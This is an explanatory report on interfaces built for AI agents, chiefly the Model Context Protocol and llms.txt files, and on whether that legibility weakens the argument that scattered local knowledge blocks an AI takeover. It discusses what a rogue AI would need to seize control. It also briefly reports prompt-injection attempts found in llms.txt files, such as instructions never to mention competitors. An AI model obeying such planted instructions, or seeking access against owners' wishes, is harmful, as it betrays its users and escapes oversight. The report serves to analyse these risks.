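# Software and websites rebuilt for AI agents, and whether this prepares the way for an AI takeover

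## The local-knowledge objection to AI takeover, and what legibility means

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over several steps, reading data and acting through software interfaces. An interface is the set of ways a person or program can read from a system and act on it. A website's pages, menus and buttons are an interface for people. Programs more often use an application programming interface (API), a documented set of requests that one program can send to another. A weather service's API, for example, might accept a town and a date and return a forecast. Since late 2024, companies and independent developers have been building interfaces for agents, and rewriting websites, documentation and internal records so that agents can navigate them.

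Their reasons are mostly commercial. But the work bears on a dispute about AI takeover, meaning an outcome in which one or more AI systems gain control over human affairs that people can no longer reverse. A leading argument against a sudden takeover is that the world is hard to understand from outside, because the knowledge that keeps factories, armies and supply chains running is spread across millions of people and private computer systems, and no single AI could get hold of it. Yet the owners of many private systems are choosing to connect them to agents. Either the argument depends less than it seems to on that knowledge staying out of AI's reach, or people are themselves removing one of the obstacles to a takeover.

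Ryan Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, described how his team at OpenAI set out to build a software product without writing any code by hand, leaving all of it to Codex, the company's coding agent. Progress was slow at first. Codex could use the code and documents in the project's repository, but not what the engineers had settled in a chat thread, put in a Google document or simply remembered. So they moved more and more of that knowledge into the repository. They tried one large instruction file, but it left less room for the task and soon went out of date, so they replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to the rest of the documentation. After five months, the repository held about a million lines of code, and Lopopolo titled part of his account "Agent legibility is the goal". The team was small (three engineers early on, seven later) and began with an empty repository,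 so it had no decades of unwritten habits to document. Still, the engineers chose to write down what they knew because it made the agent work better.

### The argument from scattered knowledge

Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist, made the argument in November 2023 in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, an essay in his newsletter Understanding AI. Lee thinks chess is a poor guide to how well computers will do at other mental tasks. He was responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* shaped much of the debate, and who expected computers to surpass people at almost every mental task by as wide a margin as they had at chess. In chess, both players see the whole board and the rules are simple and fixed, so a program can improve just by looking further ahead. When Lee was a student, he and two teammates wrote a program that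 checkmated their professor by listing every possible four-move sequence and counting pieces to score the resulting positions.

Lee argues that outside chess, knowledge matters at least as much as computing power. A bright physics student might need 20 textbooks to reach the edge of what physicists know. Another 180 would hardly help her, because they repeat the same material. To go further, she has to learn from the world by trial and error, which is slow. Thomas Edison tested 1,600 materials while looking for a light bulb filament.

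Knowledge also can't be switched from one use to another, as computing power can. Knowing a great deal about French literature will not help an AI system design a rocket. Lee infers that the best AI for rockets will probably come from rocket companies or their partners, and the best AI for chips from chip companies. The people and organisations that hold knowledge also have their own interests, so militaries and defence contractors are unlikely to teach a rogue AI to manufacture weapons. Lee writes that a lot of economically important knowledge is not in any public data set but is "locked up in the brains and private databases" of millions of people and organisations. He therefore expects many AI systems with different strengths, none of them in a position to take over.

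The argument about private knowledge is compatible with very capable AI. In his Understanding AI essay, Lee allows that AI systems may eventually surpass people at almost all cognitive tasks, which he calls the weak superintelligence thesis. He rejects the strong thesis, that a single system will master a wide range of tasks so rapidly that it can take over the world. He also suspected that performance on many tasks would level off near the human level, but the argument doesn't depend on that guess.

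The local-knowledge objection depends on knowledge staying where it is. Knowledge of rocket design may be useless for making chips, but a single AI system could still draw on both kinds of knowledge if a rocket company and a chip company each gave it access. The owner of a database can quickly grant that access by issuing a password, but there is no equivalent for knowledge that exists only in people's heads.

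Lee later relied on other arguments. In 2025 he reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone. He was still unconvinced, but his review, Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, emphasized that complex systems are unpredictable, that slow experiments are necessary, and that governments and large companies already control the resources a rogue AI would want. He added that people could ask rival AI systems for help. Better documentation does not weaken the argument about resources, because that argument is about who may use them, regardless of who understands them.

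*Fear Not Malevolent AI Robots*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, makes a bolder version of the argument. It draws on the "distributed knowledge problem" from the economist Friedrich Hayek's last book, *The Fatal Conceit*, which holds that nobody can capture and assess all the information that countless independent economic decisions generate. Even making a pencil takes the unplanned cooperation of millions of people, as Leonard Read's well-known essay *I, Pencil* describes. The article also appeals to chaos theory, claiming that an omniscient AI could not predict the weather for the day after tomorrow, though forecasters already do this fairly well. These are arguments against an AI that knows everything, but seizing control might require much less knowledge, so Lee's narrower claim about particular knowledge held by particular people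 is harder to dismiss.

### Local knowledge and tacit knowledge

Both versions go back to Hayek's argument against central planning. Hayek thought economists of his day treated running an economy as a logic problem, in which the planner is given everyone's preferences and all the available means and works out the best allocation. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) objected that nobody ever has all this information. A panel of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, but it would lack what he called "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", or local knowledge for short. His examples are people whose work economists tended to look down on, such as a shipper who earns a living by filling tramp steamers that would otherwise sail empty or half empty, and an estate agent who knows which opportunities are open at the moment. They know useful facts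 that may stop being true next week, rather than general laws.

Hayek argues that such knowledge can't reach a central planning board intact, because the board works from statistics, and compiling statistics means lumping together things that differ in location, quality and other particulars. The decision may depend on exactly those differences. The facts also keep changing, and goods keep flowing only because one supplier steps in at once when another fails to deliver. Hayek therefore leaves the decision to the "man on the spot", who learns what he needs to know about the rest of the economy from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise on it, though few of them ever find out why it is scarce.

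Hayek was writing about information reported as totals and averages. A live record of the free space on each ship keeps the detail that such figures leave out, and a computer can read millions of these records. That weakens his point about statistics, but not his observation that people can use such knowledge only with the holder's active cooperation.

The shipper could tell someone that his hold was half empty, but some know-how is harder to share. Know-how that people use but cannot fully put into words is called tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) began with the cyclist, who keeps his balance without being able to explain how, and may even have a mistaken theory of it. Medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but they can't use the list until they have practised at the bedside. Faces are also hard to describe.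 The British police of the time had a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the result was still only one clue among others.

Polanyi thought this kind of knowledge could be partly described. Motion studies can identify some of the movements that make up a skill, which helps in training, but a learner who knows every movement must still find the knack of combining them. Careful documentation will therefore capture what the shipper knows sooner than what the doctor knows, and most jobs require some of both kinds of knowledge.

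### Legibility, imposed and voluntary

Hayek's planner fails because he lacks knowledge. But the political theorist Jacob T. Levy observed in a 2010 letter to Cato Unbound, the Cato Institute's online magazine, that the planners studied by the political scientist James C. Scott reshape society until they know much of what they need for their purposes, and that they often succeed. Scott called the quality they seek legibility, the degree to which an outsider can read and act on something without the help of those who know it from within.

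In Cato Unbound's *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), Scott explained legibility with a road in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, since that is where it goes, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Both names work for locals, but several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road, so an ambulance dispatcher who hears that name from an injured driver has to ask which one. State maps label the road Route 77, a number no other state road has. An API does something similar for a computer system by giving each thing one unambiguous name and each request a fixed form, so that a stranger can use the system.

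Surnames have a similar history. Until at least the fourteenth century most Europeans had only a given name, and neighbours added a trade, a father's name or a nickname when they needed to tell two people apart. These names were little use to an official from elsewhere, who had to rely on a local guide and could easily be misled. In 1427 Florence attempted a census of its subjects' names, ages, wealth and land. A third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a fifth in the secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside, so surnames were generally rarer where the administration had less presence. The census failed, which Scott's Cato Unbound essay attributes largely to foot-dragging by Tuscans who had little doubt about the census's purpose. Western states still imposed fixed surnames in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries by making them a condition of citizenship.

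Making a thing legible can also change it. Foresters in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony first counted timber and ignored the other things people took from the woods, such as fodder, thatch and medicinal bark. Then they planted new forests, each of a single species and age, in straight rows that were easy to count and cut. For nearly a century yields were steady and costs low. After that the soil was depleted and growth declined. The new forests were also far more vulnerable to disease and storms than the ones they had replaced.

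The states in these cases imposed legibility, often on people who resisted, whereas companies that prepare their software for agents are mostly describing their own property. Lee drew this distinction in *Coordination vs. Coercion* (Cato Unbound, 2010), thirteen years before his essay on AI. Replying to the economist Donald J. Boudreaux, who had stressed the economic gains from standardisation, Lee pointed out that millions of organisations joined the internet because they wanted what was on it. Internet addresses are as uniform as any state register, yet the internet makes people and documents easy to find "only if they want to be found". People adopt voluntary standards only as far as they find them useful, and Lee concluded that such standards serve central, coercive projects less well.

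A shipping line that describes its booking system for agents is producing voluntary legibility in this sense, because it writes the description itself, for its own benefit, and decides what to leave out. Every standard discards something, as Lee noted in Cato Unbound's *Of Hayek and Rubber Tomatoes* (2010). Lee uses the tomatoes of the title to show what happens when a standard discards what the customer cared about. But the shipping line can also omit information on purpose, such as by publishing sailing dates and keeping its customer list private, whereas a Tuscan farmer who wanted privacy had to stall the census-taker.

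Cases differ in how voluntary they are. Scott made this point in a 2010 reply in Cato Unbound, with examples ranging from ethnic categories, which colonial officials imposed on people, to language, which speakers keep changing regardless of what the academies prefer. He also thought that large firms simplify as drastically as states when doing so is profitable. A company that opens its systems because its competitors have done so falls somewhere between compulsion and free choice.

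Consenting to make something legible also doesn't determine who will read it later. In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, Boudreaux observed that standard names help traders coordinate over long distances and would help marauders in the same way. American lenders identify borrowers by their Social Security numbers, which the government issued for its own purposes. Likewise, whatever a company writes for its customers' agents is open to any other agent that can reach it.

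Some of the describing may be unnecessary. *Seeing Like a Data Structure*, published on Schneier on Security in 2024, applied Scott's idea to software, arguing that people no longer need to create legibility by hand because they can feed raw data to AI tools that approximate it. The result may be legible to another program but not to the person nominally in charge.

### What an agent would need

"Readable by agents" covers several things, and an agent can have some of them without the rest. Hayek's half-empty steamer can illustrate this if we imagine an agent with cargo to send.

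The agent has to find out that such a ship exists, where it is going, and that it has room. Registers and catalogues supply this information, and the states Scott describes put much of their effort into compiling them. To use the booking system, the agent also has to know what request to send, in what form, and what the reply means. API documentation covers this.

Permission, the right to carry out an action, is separate from legibility. An owner grants it by issuing credentials such as a password or an access key. An agent may have a complete description of the booking system but no account with the shipping line. A weapons manufacturer could in principle publish a full manual for its production software and still give nobody access.

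Operating the system well also takes judgement. Even if an agent has an account and can book, whether it should may depend on things that a shipping clerk picks up over the years: that one captain always sails two days late, that a certain port hardly works in the week before a holiday, that this cargo will spoil in that hold. The clerk could write some of this down if anyone asked. Some of it is closer to what Polanyi's doctor knows at the bedside, and the clerk could only say that the booking looked wrong.

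Lee's argument draws on all four without separating them. A private database hides what exists and how things work until its owner connects it. A military that refuses to help a rogue AI withholds permission as well as knowledge, and much of what people have in their heads is judgement. Interfaces for agents are mainly meant to help agents find and operate things. It is much less obvious whether they also loosen permission or convey any of the judgement. An AI that tried to take control would need both on a very large scale, against the wishes of the people who now hold them.

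## How the Model Context Protocol lets an agent use a service

An API lets outsiders operate a system such as a shipping line's bookings, but a programmer usually has to read the documentation, write a connector between that service and one application, and repair it when the API changes. Connecting 10 AI applications to 100 services this way can take up to 10 × 100 = 1,000 connectors. If all the applications and services follow one standard, each implements it once, which makes 10 + 100 = 110 implementations. An eleventh application then needs one more implementation instead of up to 100 connectors.

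The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets AI applications discover and use outside tools and data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released it in November 2024. According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), even the best models had little access to outside data because every new source required a custom implementation.

This arithmetic slightly overstates the standard's benefit, because few applications need all 100 services, and the owner of each service still has to describe its functions well and decide who may use them. But the owner no longer has to know in advance which applications will connect.

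### One booking, step by step

Imagine a bicycle repair shop that takes appointments through its website. The owner would like customers' AI assistants to make bookings too, so she pays a developer to write an MCP server, a program that offers a service's functions and data to agents through MCP. It sits in front of the shop's existing booking system and passes requests on to it. The server offers three tools, which are named functions that an agent can call: `find_free_slots`, `book_repair` and `cancel_booking`. The developer defines the second like this:

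```json
{
  "name": "book_repair",
  "description": "Book a repair. Call find_free_slots first and use a slot_id from its reply. Agree the time with the customer before booking. We do not repair cracked frames.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "slot_id": { "type": "string" },
      "job": { "enum": ["puncture", "brakes", "gears", "service"] },
      "phone": { "type": "string" }
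    },
    "required": ["slot_id", "job", "phone"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": false, "destructiveHint": false }
}
```

An agent calls the tool by its name. The description is plain English for the model to read. The input schema uses a standard notation called JSON Schema to specify what a call must contain. In this case, a call must contain a slot, a phone number and one of four kinds of job. The annotations are optional safety labels.

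On the customer's side, the agent consists of a model and an application around it, called the host. Claude Desktop and the code editor Visual Studio Code are both hosts. The host creates a separate client for each server it connects to, and that client exchanges messages with the server (architecture overview, Model Context Protocol, 2026). The model only reads and writes text, while the host communicates with the repair shop through a client.

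Once the customer has connected the shop's server to her assistant, the host asks what tools there are. Leaving out some details about versions that accompany every message, the request is one line:

```json
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/list" }
```

The server replies with the definitions of its three tools and specifies how long the host may keep the list before requesting it again. The host adds these definitions to those from every other server the customer has connected, such as her calendar, and gives them all to the model.

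The customer now writes that her back brake is rubbing and she needs the bicycle by Friday. The model compares this with the descriptions. It could go straight to `book_repair`, but the description requires a slot number from `find_free_slots`, so it chooses that tool first. Choosing means writing out the tool's name and inputs in a set form. The host intercepts this text, works out which server it belongs to, and sends the call:

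```json
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
  "params": { "name": "find_free_slots",
              "arguments": { "job": "brakes", "before": "2026-12-11" } } }
```

The shop's server looks in the booking system and returns two free slots, one on Wednesday morning and one on Thursday afternoon, each with a number. The host adds this result to the text the model reads, and the model decides what to do next. It might use the calendar tool, find that the customer is at work on Wednesday, and suggest Thursday. If she agrees, it calls `book_repair` with the Thursday slot, and the server returns a confirmation. Nobody at the shop or at the company behind the assistant has written code specifically to connect this assistant to this shop.

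If someone else takes the Thursday slot first, the server returns a result marked as an error, with an explanation the model can act on, such as "That slot has gone. Please search again." The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers these messages, separates such errors from faults in the request itself, such as the name of a tool that doesn't exist, which a model is less likely to be able to fix. The server may also need something from the customer, such as her consent to a deposit, which it requests through a process called elicitation. It replies that it requires more input and attaches a question. The host then asks her the question and sends the original call again with her answer.

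The model works from the conversation, the tool definitions and the results. It doesn't need the customer's password for the shop or the server's address, because the host handles the connection and the credentials. The host also controls what the customer sees. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, and that the host show the inputs before sending them. These are only recommendations, and MCP does not dictate how an application uses its model. One assistant may require the customer to approve every call to the repair shop, while another may make the booking and tell the customer afterwards.

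Besides tools, servers can offer resources and prompts. Resources are data for the host to load, such as the shop's price list. Prompts are reusable templates, such as a standard set of questions for describing a fault.

### Descriptions and safety labels

The input schema determines whether a call is valid, but a valid call can still be wrong for the situation. If the description of `book_repair` were just "Books a repair", an agent could fill in every field with a valid value and still book a bicycle with a cracked frame under "service". A programmer who was unsure would ring the shop, but a model that is first given the tool halfway through a conversation has little to go on besides the name, the schema and the description. The description therefore has to include what a regular customer would know.

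The project's architecture overview accordingly asks developers to explain what a tool does and when to use it. *Tools* gives an example from online shopping. If a server deletes a basket after 24 hours without activity, the description of the tool that creates baskets should mention this, so the model can take it into account before creating one. The repair shop might add that it closes early on Saturdays, or that a "service" takes two days. This is some of the local knowledge that Hayek wrote about, and the owner can publish it in a sentence if she thinks to include it.

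A tool's name has to be unique only within its server, so a customer who has connected two repair shops may have two tools called `book_repair`. The specification advises hosts to tell them apart, for example by putting an identifier for the server in front of each tool's name. It warns against using a server's self-reported name as that identifier, since two servers may share it.

Long lists of tools also cause problems. The Model Context Protocol maintainers wrote in August 2026 that when a server offers a hundred tools, the model has to read every tool's definition before the user has asked anything, and that it tends to choose tools less well as the list grows. Lopopolo's team had a similar problem with its single large instruction file. The maintainers' roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026) includes work on "progressive discovery", in which agents look up a server's tools as they need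 them.

Since late November 2026, developers have also been able to put instructions in skills, which are packages of guidance for the model that servers supply alongside their tools. The feature is in public beta in Claude, according to Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026). *Claude的MCP迎来升级* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says skills were added because tool names and descriptions could explain what a server could do, but not how to handle a particular business situation. A skill can hold specialist knowledge, good practice and procedures with several steps, and Claude loads it only when relevant. Shopify, which hosts online stores, uses skills to help Claude design and update those stores. The repair shop could write one on how to question a customer about a noisy gear before deciding which job to book.

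The safety labels cover only how much harm a call might do. `readOnlyHint` marks a tool that changes nothing, such as `find_free_slots`. Among tools that do change something, `destructiveHint` distinguishes those that may delete or overwrite from those that only add. Booking a repair adds an appointment, so the developer set both labels to false in the definition above. For `cancel_booking`, `destructiveHint` should be true. `idempotentHint` records whether repeating an identical call has any extra effect, and `openWorldHint` records whether the tool deals with an open-ended outside world, as a web search does.

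A host can use the labels to run read-only tools without interrupting the customer and to ask for her approval before running a destructive one. But the server's developer writes the labels, and nothing in the protocol checks them. A developer could mark `cancel_booking` as read-only by mistake or on purpose. The specification therefore requires clients to treat the labels as untrustworthy unless they come from a trusted server. Even accurate labels reveal little about the combined effect of many calls. An agent could book every slot in December without using a destructive tool, and the shop would lose a month's business. To prevent that, the server has to limit what each account may do.

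### From one company's project to a shared standard

MCP began in the summer of 2024, when David Soria Parra suggested an open protocol to his colleague Justin Spahr-Summers, and the two spent the next few months building it. This account comes from *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), which the project's two lead maintainers wrote for its second anniversary. Anthropic published the protocol as open source on 25 November 2024.

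The first version mainly suited software on the user's own computer. On the day of the release, the developer Simon Willison (2024), in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, described how the Claude Desktop app started each server as a separate program on the same machine, so the repair shop would have had to persuade every customer to install its server. A second version, in March 2025, added remote servers and a way for users to authorise access to them, so one server on the internet could serve all the shop's customers. June 2025 brought elicitation and structured results, which programs can process more reliably than prose.

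Control of the standard also widened. In July 2025 the project adopted formal rules that let anyone propose a change. In December 2025 MCP moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body under the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that also looks after widely used open-source projects such as Kubernetes and PyTorch. By 22 October 2026 the new foundation had 305 member organisations, including Ant Group, the Royal Bank of Canada and the Gates Foundation (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

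A small group of core maintainers decides which proposals enter a new version. One of them, Caitie McCaffrey, works at Microsoft. Soria Parra is still a lead maintainer, so the move took the project out of one company's control without replacing the people who run it. The maintainers control the format of messages, but not whether the repair shop offers a server, which tools the server includes, or when the owner switches it off.

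### What changed on 28 July 2026

The fifth version of the specification, dated 28 July 2026, made MCP stateless, which means that each request contains everything the server needs to interpret it, so the server does not have to remember earlier requests.

Suppose the repair shop has become a national chain and runs three identical copies of its server behind a load balancer, a program that shares out incoming requests. Under the previous version, from November 2025, a customer's assistant opened with a message that gave its protocol version and capabilities. The copy that received it, say copy A, could answer with a session number, which the assistant then had to attach to every later request. Copies B and C had no record of the session. The chain could either send all of that customer's requests to copy A, an arrangement known as sticky routing, or keep the sessions in a database that all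 three copies could use.

Both solutions were awkward. The Model Context Protocol maintainers wrote in their March 2026 roadmap that stateful sessions "fight with load balancers". McCaffrey (2026), in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, noted that operators faced this problem even when the functions they offered were stateless. A search for free slots, for instance, doesn't depend on the search before it.

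The July version dropped the opening exchange and the session number. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and normally the client's identity, so the load balancer can send a customer's first request to copy A and her second to copy C. An assistant can still ask about a server's capabilities beforehand, but it doesn't have to.

The chain may still want to remember some things, such as a slot it is holding while the customer decides. The server can include a reference number for the hold in its result. The model passes the number back when it calls the next tool, and any copy of the server can look it up. The Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers wrote in the release announcement that they had found this works better than hidden session data, because the model can see the number and use it with several tools.

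Most of the savings come from work that servers no longer do. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP*, GitHub, which hosts software code, removed its session database, so it no longer has to write to it for every new connection and read from it for every request. GitHub also stopped opening each message to find details for its logs and security scans, because those details are now in the message's headers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) adds that servers can run on "serverless" platforms, where the operator does not maintain a machine. And because replies to listing requests now include an expiry time, hosts can reuse a list of tools instead of fetching it repeatedly. These changes matter much more to a service that handles millions of calls than to a single shop with one copy of its server, which would hardly notice them.

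The redesign also made it easier for servers to ask users questions. Previously, a server had to keep a connection open until the user answered. Supabase, a database company, already ran its server without sessions, so it could not easily ask such questions. Under the new version, its tools can stop and check with the user before creating a project that costs money or running a query that would delete data. According to the Model Context Protocol project's announcement of the release candidate, a server may ask the user a question only while it is processing a request from that user's client, so users don't receive unsolicited prompts.

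Older software will not stop working at once, because features that the maintainers retire must remain available for at least twelve months. The Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) announces that the next version is due on 30 March 2027, three months later than first planned, and that the maintainers intend to publish one every March and September from then on. One of their priorities is a standard way for agents to identify themselves, since the present system relies on a person with a web browser to approve access.

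### What the download figures measure

Developers rarely write MCP's messages by hand. They use a software development kit (SDK), a library of ready-made code for a particular programming language. In July 2026 Anthropic reported more than 400 million SDK downloads a month, four times the level at the start of the year. Soria Parra and Delimarsky reported more than 700 million in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from more than 90 million in November 2025. The SDKs have been downloaded more than 5 billion times since launch, including over 4.5 billion times in the past year.

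These figures count downloads, not users or services. Much software is built and tested automatically, and each run may download the SDK again, so one busy development team can generate thousands of downloads a month. Other packages include the SDK, and people who install them may never use it. The figures can also understate use, since the repair shop's developer might download the SDK once and then use it to serve every cyclist in town for a year. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* (2026), a market-tracking page, similarly describes downloads of the packages for individual servers as "not revenue and not calls".

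Tool calls are a more direct measure of use. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that calls by ChatGPT users more than doubled in the month to August 2026 and reached 98 times their January level. A low starting level can produce a large ratio, so this is better evidence of growth than of size. The same article mentions that one service, Resend, passed a million calls in a month. A figure from Honeycomb, whose software helps engineers monitor their systems, gives a better idea of agents' share of use. In July its director of AI strategy wrote, in a statement for the specification's release, that agents were making nearly 20% of all monthly interactive queries. Honeycomb's customers are software engineers, who took up agents early, so the share may be well below that in other kinds of business.

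### Protocols between agents

In the repair-shop example, only the customer has an agent. The shop's server only carries out the calls it receives. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced in April 2025 and handed to the Linux Foundation that June, is for cases where both sides have an agent. An agent that supports A2A publishes an "agent card", a short file that lists what it can do and how to reach it. Other agents send it requests as messages, and it works out how to fulfil them.

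With A2A, the customer's assistant could tell the shop's agent that a brake is rubbing, that the bicycle must be ready by Friday and that the budget is €60. The shop's agent might ask which type of brake it is, check the stock of parts and make an offer. It might well use MCP to reach the shop's calendar. The two protocols overlap more now that an MCP server can accept a long job, run its own agent in the background and deliver the result later. Claude supports this through an extension called Tasks.

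Offering MCP tools exposes more of the shop's business than having its own agent answer customers' agents would. To use the tools well, a customer's agent needs instructions on when to book which job, so the owner has to write them where outsiders can read them. Her own agent could apply the same rules privately and reply with only a price and a time.

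## How websites describe themselves and offer functions to agents

The bicycle repair shop needed an MCP server before agents could call its tools. Most small businesses have only a website, but an agent that controls a web browser can use that too. The agent opens the booking page and has to work out from the page what it can do there.

An agent can read a page's HTML, the code that defines its headings, buttons and fields. The browser turns it into a tree of nested elements called the Document Object Model (DOM). The browser also produces an accessibility tree, a simplified version for screen readers, with an entry such as "button, Continue" for each control. The agent can also take a screenshot and choose where to click. Many agents combine these methods.

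Screenshots, the DOM and the accessibility tree all have drawbacks. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (Lù, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) points out that a screenshot doesn't show the choices inside a closed drop-down menu. The DOM does contain those choices, but they are mixed with layout code and identifiers irrelevant to the task. The DOM of a very large page can exceed a million tokens, the fragments of text that models process. At $2 per million tokens, reading a million-token page at each of 20 steps would cost $40. The repair shop's page would cost far less. The accessibility tree is usually shorter, but a post on neilosman-com.pages.dev notes that it represents controls rather than tasks. An agent might find a date field, four radio buttons and a "Continue" button, with no sign that together they book a repair or that the shop refuses cracked frames.

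Website owners can make this easier by giving agents better text to read, or functions to call. The simplest convention is a text file.

### llms.txt

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI company Answer.AI, proposed the file two months before Anthropic released MCP. Howard (2024), in */llms.txt*, suggested that each site publish a short guide for language models at a predictable address, its main address followed by `/llms.txt`. Anyone who wants to give a model the important parts of a website has to decide whether to include every page, or links to other sites, or a program's source code. Howard thought the site's authors were the best people to choose. The repair shop's file might look like this:

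```markdown
# Canal Street Cycles

> Bicycle repair shop. Most repairs take two days. By appointment only.

We do not repair cracked frames or electric motors.

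## Repairs

- [Prices](/prices.md): What each job costs, including parts
- [Booking](/booking.md): How to book, change or cancel a repair

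## Optional

- [History](/history.md): How the shop began
```

The format is Markdown, a simple way of marking headings and links in plain text. The file starts with a title, which is the only compulsory part, followed by a summary, any notes from the owner, and lists of links, each of which can have a short explanation. Links to pages that an agent can skip conventionally go under the heading "Optional". The links end in `.md` because Howard also asked sites to publish plain Markdown copies of their useful pages, without menus, advertisements or scripts. An agent reads the short file first, then fetches only the pages it needs.

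The name llms.txt resembles that of `robots.txt`, a much older file in which owners state which parts of a site automated visitors may access. Crawlers can ignore `robots.txt`, but reputable ones obey it. An llms.txt file makes a site more legible by describing its content, but does not grant or refuse access. A sitemap lists all of a site's pages for search engines, whereas the owner selects and explains the links in an llms.txt file.

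Many site owners confuse llms.txt with `robots.txt`. Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the public web, requested llms.txt files and a longer variant from millions of sites. Its paper *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) reports that about one in ten successful replies contained the site's `robots.txt` instead. Other owners had written access rules into llms.txt, where they have no effect. Thirty-two files included rules to shut out Common Crawl's own crawler. Staff could check `robots.txt` for 31 of those sites, and none blocked the crawler there.

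### Who requests the files, and who writes them

Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing software, had the data to check whether anyone reads llms.txt. Linehan (2026), in *We Analyzed 137K Sites*, examined 137,210 domains that use its analytics service and had visitors in May 2026. About 38,000 of them, or 28%, published an llms.txt file. Nothing requested 97% of those files during the month, whether a bot or a person. The other 3%, roughly 1,100 files, received about 22,000 requests between them:

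| Source of the request | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| Tools that audit sites for search engine optimisation | 21.7% |
| AI agents and services built for them | 10.5% |
| Crawlers that collect training data for AI models | 5.3% |
| AI assistants looking something up for a user | 2.5% |
| AI search engines | 1.1% |
| Unidentified bots | 14.9% |
| General web crawlers, such as Google's | 13.1% |
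| Tools that check AI readiness or study llms.txt | 12.1% |
| Tools that identify the technology a site uses | 11.6% |
| People | about 4% |
| Link previews in chat and social apps | 2.9% |

Ahrefs' own crawlers made nearly half of the requests in the first row. All the AI tools together made about 4,300 requests, or roughly one for every nine published files. This may overstate their use of the files, since a bot can download a file without acting on it. The 28% is probably high too, because Ahrefs' customers know more about search marketing than most site owners. Common Crawl got a text file from 11.7% of the hosts in its sample, and cites an estimate of about 2% from the Web Almanac for 2025. These surveys covered different populations, so the figures don't show a trend.

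Many site owners published an llms.txt file hoping to appear in AI-generated answers. Google gave them conflicting advice. In late May 2026, its guide for site owners said that generative search did not require the file, but a few days later its Chrome team added a check for it to Lighthouse, a tool that audits web pages. John Mueller, who advises site owners for Google, explained that the file was "not done for search" and called it a temporary crutch for AI coding tools.

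The contents also suggest that few owners gave the file much thought. Common Crawl analysed 584,107 files and found that software had generated about two thirds of them from templates. Wix, which lets people build websites without programming, accounts for 41%. All in One SEO, a plug-in for the publishing system WordPress, writes no summary and typically lists 138 links, so its files are effectively sitemaps. Another 14,711 files come from unused domains registered with GoDaddy and advertise the domain for sale. Some people had evidently asked a chatbot to write the file and left in placeholders such as "[Insert company name]".

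Half of the files have the title, summary and lists of links that the format calls for. Only a third explain what the links lead to, and more than a fifth have no links in the expected format. Howard wanted site authors to contribute their knowledge of what matters, which a template can't supply. For example, a template for the repair shop would list its booking page but omit any mention of cracked frames.

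Wix's template also points agents to an MCP service, which is the main reason that 45% of all the files mention MCP. The service is more useful than a list of pages because an agent that reads one of these files can call tools instead of interpreting the website.

Site owners can also use text written for agents to try to manipulate them, a technique called prompt injection. Common Crawl searched for the most blatant attempts and found four real ones, including a researcher's test and a request that the reader become a catgirl. Another 102 files had promotional instructions, such as telling agents never to mention competitors. These are minimum figures, because Common Crawl searched for known phrases and would have missed subtler attempts.

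### Why coding agents are a partial exception

Coding agents have a stronger reason to fetch these files. To write code that uses a software library, an agent needs the exact name of each function and the inputs it accepts, for the right version. A model may have been trained on an older version, and one wrong name can stop the program from working. The information is already text, and the library's developers have good reason to keep it accurate.

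Open MPI, a library for programs that run on many computers at once, publishes documentation for coding assistants. Its developers wanted the assistants to get each function's correct form without extracting it from web pages designed for people. They also did not want to maintain a second manual by hand that might come to contradict the first.

Howard wrote in *The /llms.txt file, v2* (August 2026) that agents use the files most for software documentation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish them for their own developer documentation. *Changes* (2026), the notes on the revision, adds that coding agents use the files "reliably". Linehan's data partly supports this, since Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, requested llms.txt more often than any AI search engine or assistant did. But all agents and their supporting services made only about 2,300 requests in the month, and she did not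 test whether Claude Code's requests were mostly for documentation. She also looked for published files only at the root of each domain, whereas many projects keep theirs with the documentation, for example at `/docs/llms.txt`.

### Asking a site a question with NLWeb

With llms.txt, the agent still has to find the answer in the site's pages. NLWeb, an open-source project that Microsoft introduced in May 2025, moves this work to the site. The owner sets up an address ending in `/ask`, where people and agents can send questions in ordinary language.

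NLWeb relies on schema.org, a shared vocabulary that many sites already use to label facts for search engines. A recipe site can label the cooking time and the number of servings, and a shop can label a price and its currency. R. V. Guha, who led the creation of NLWeb, also co-founded schema.org.

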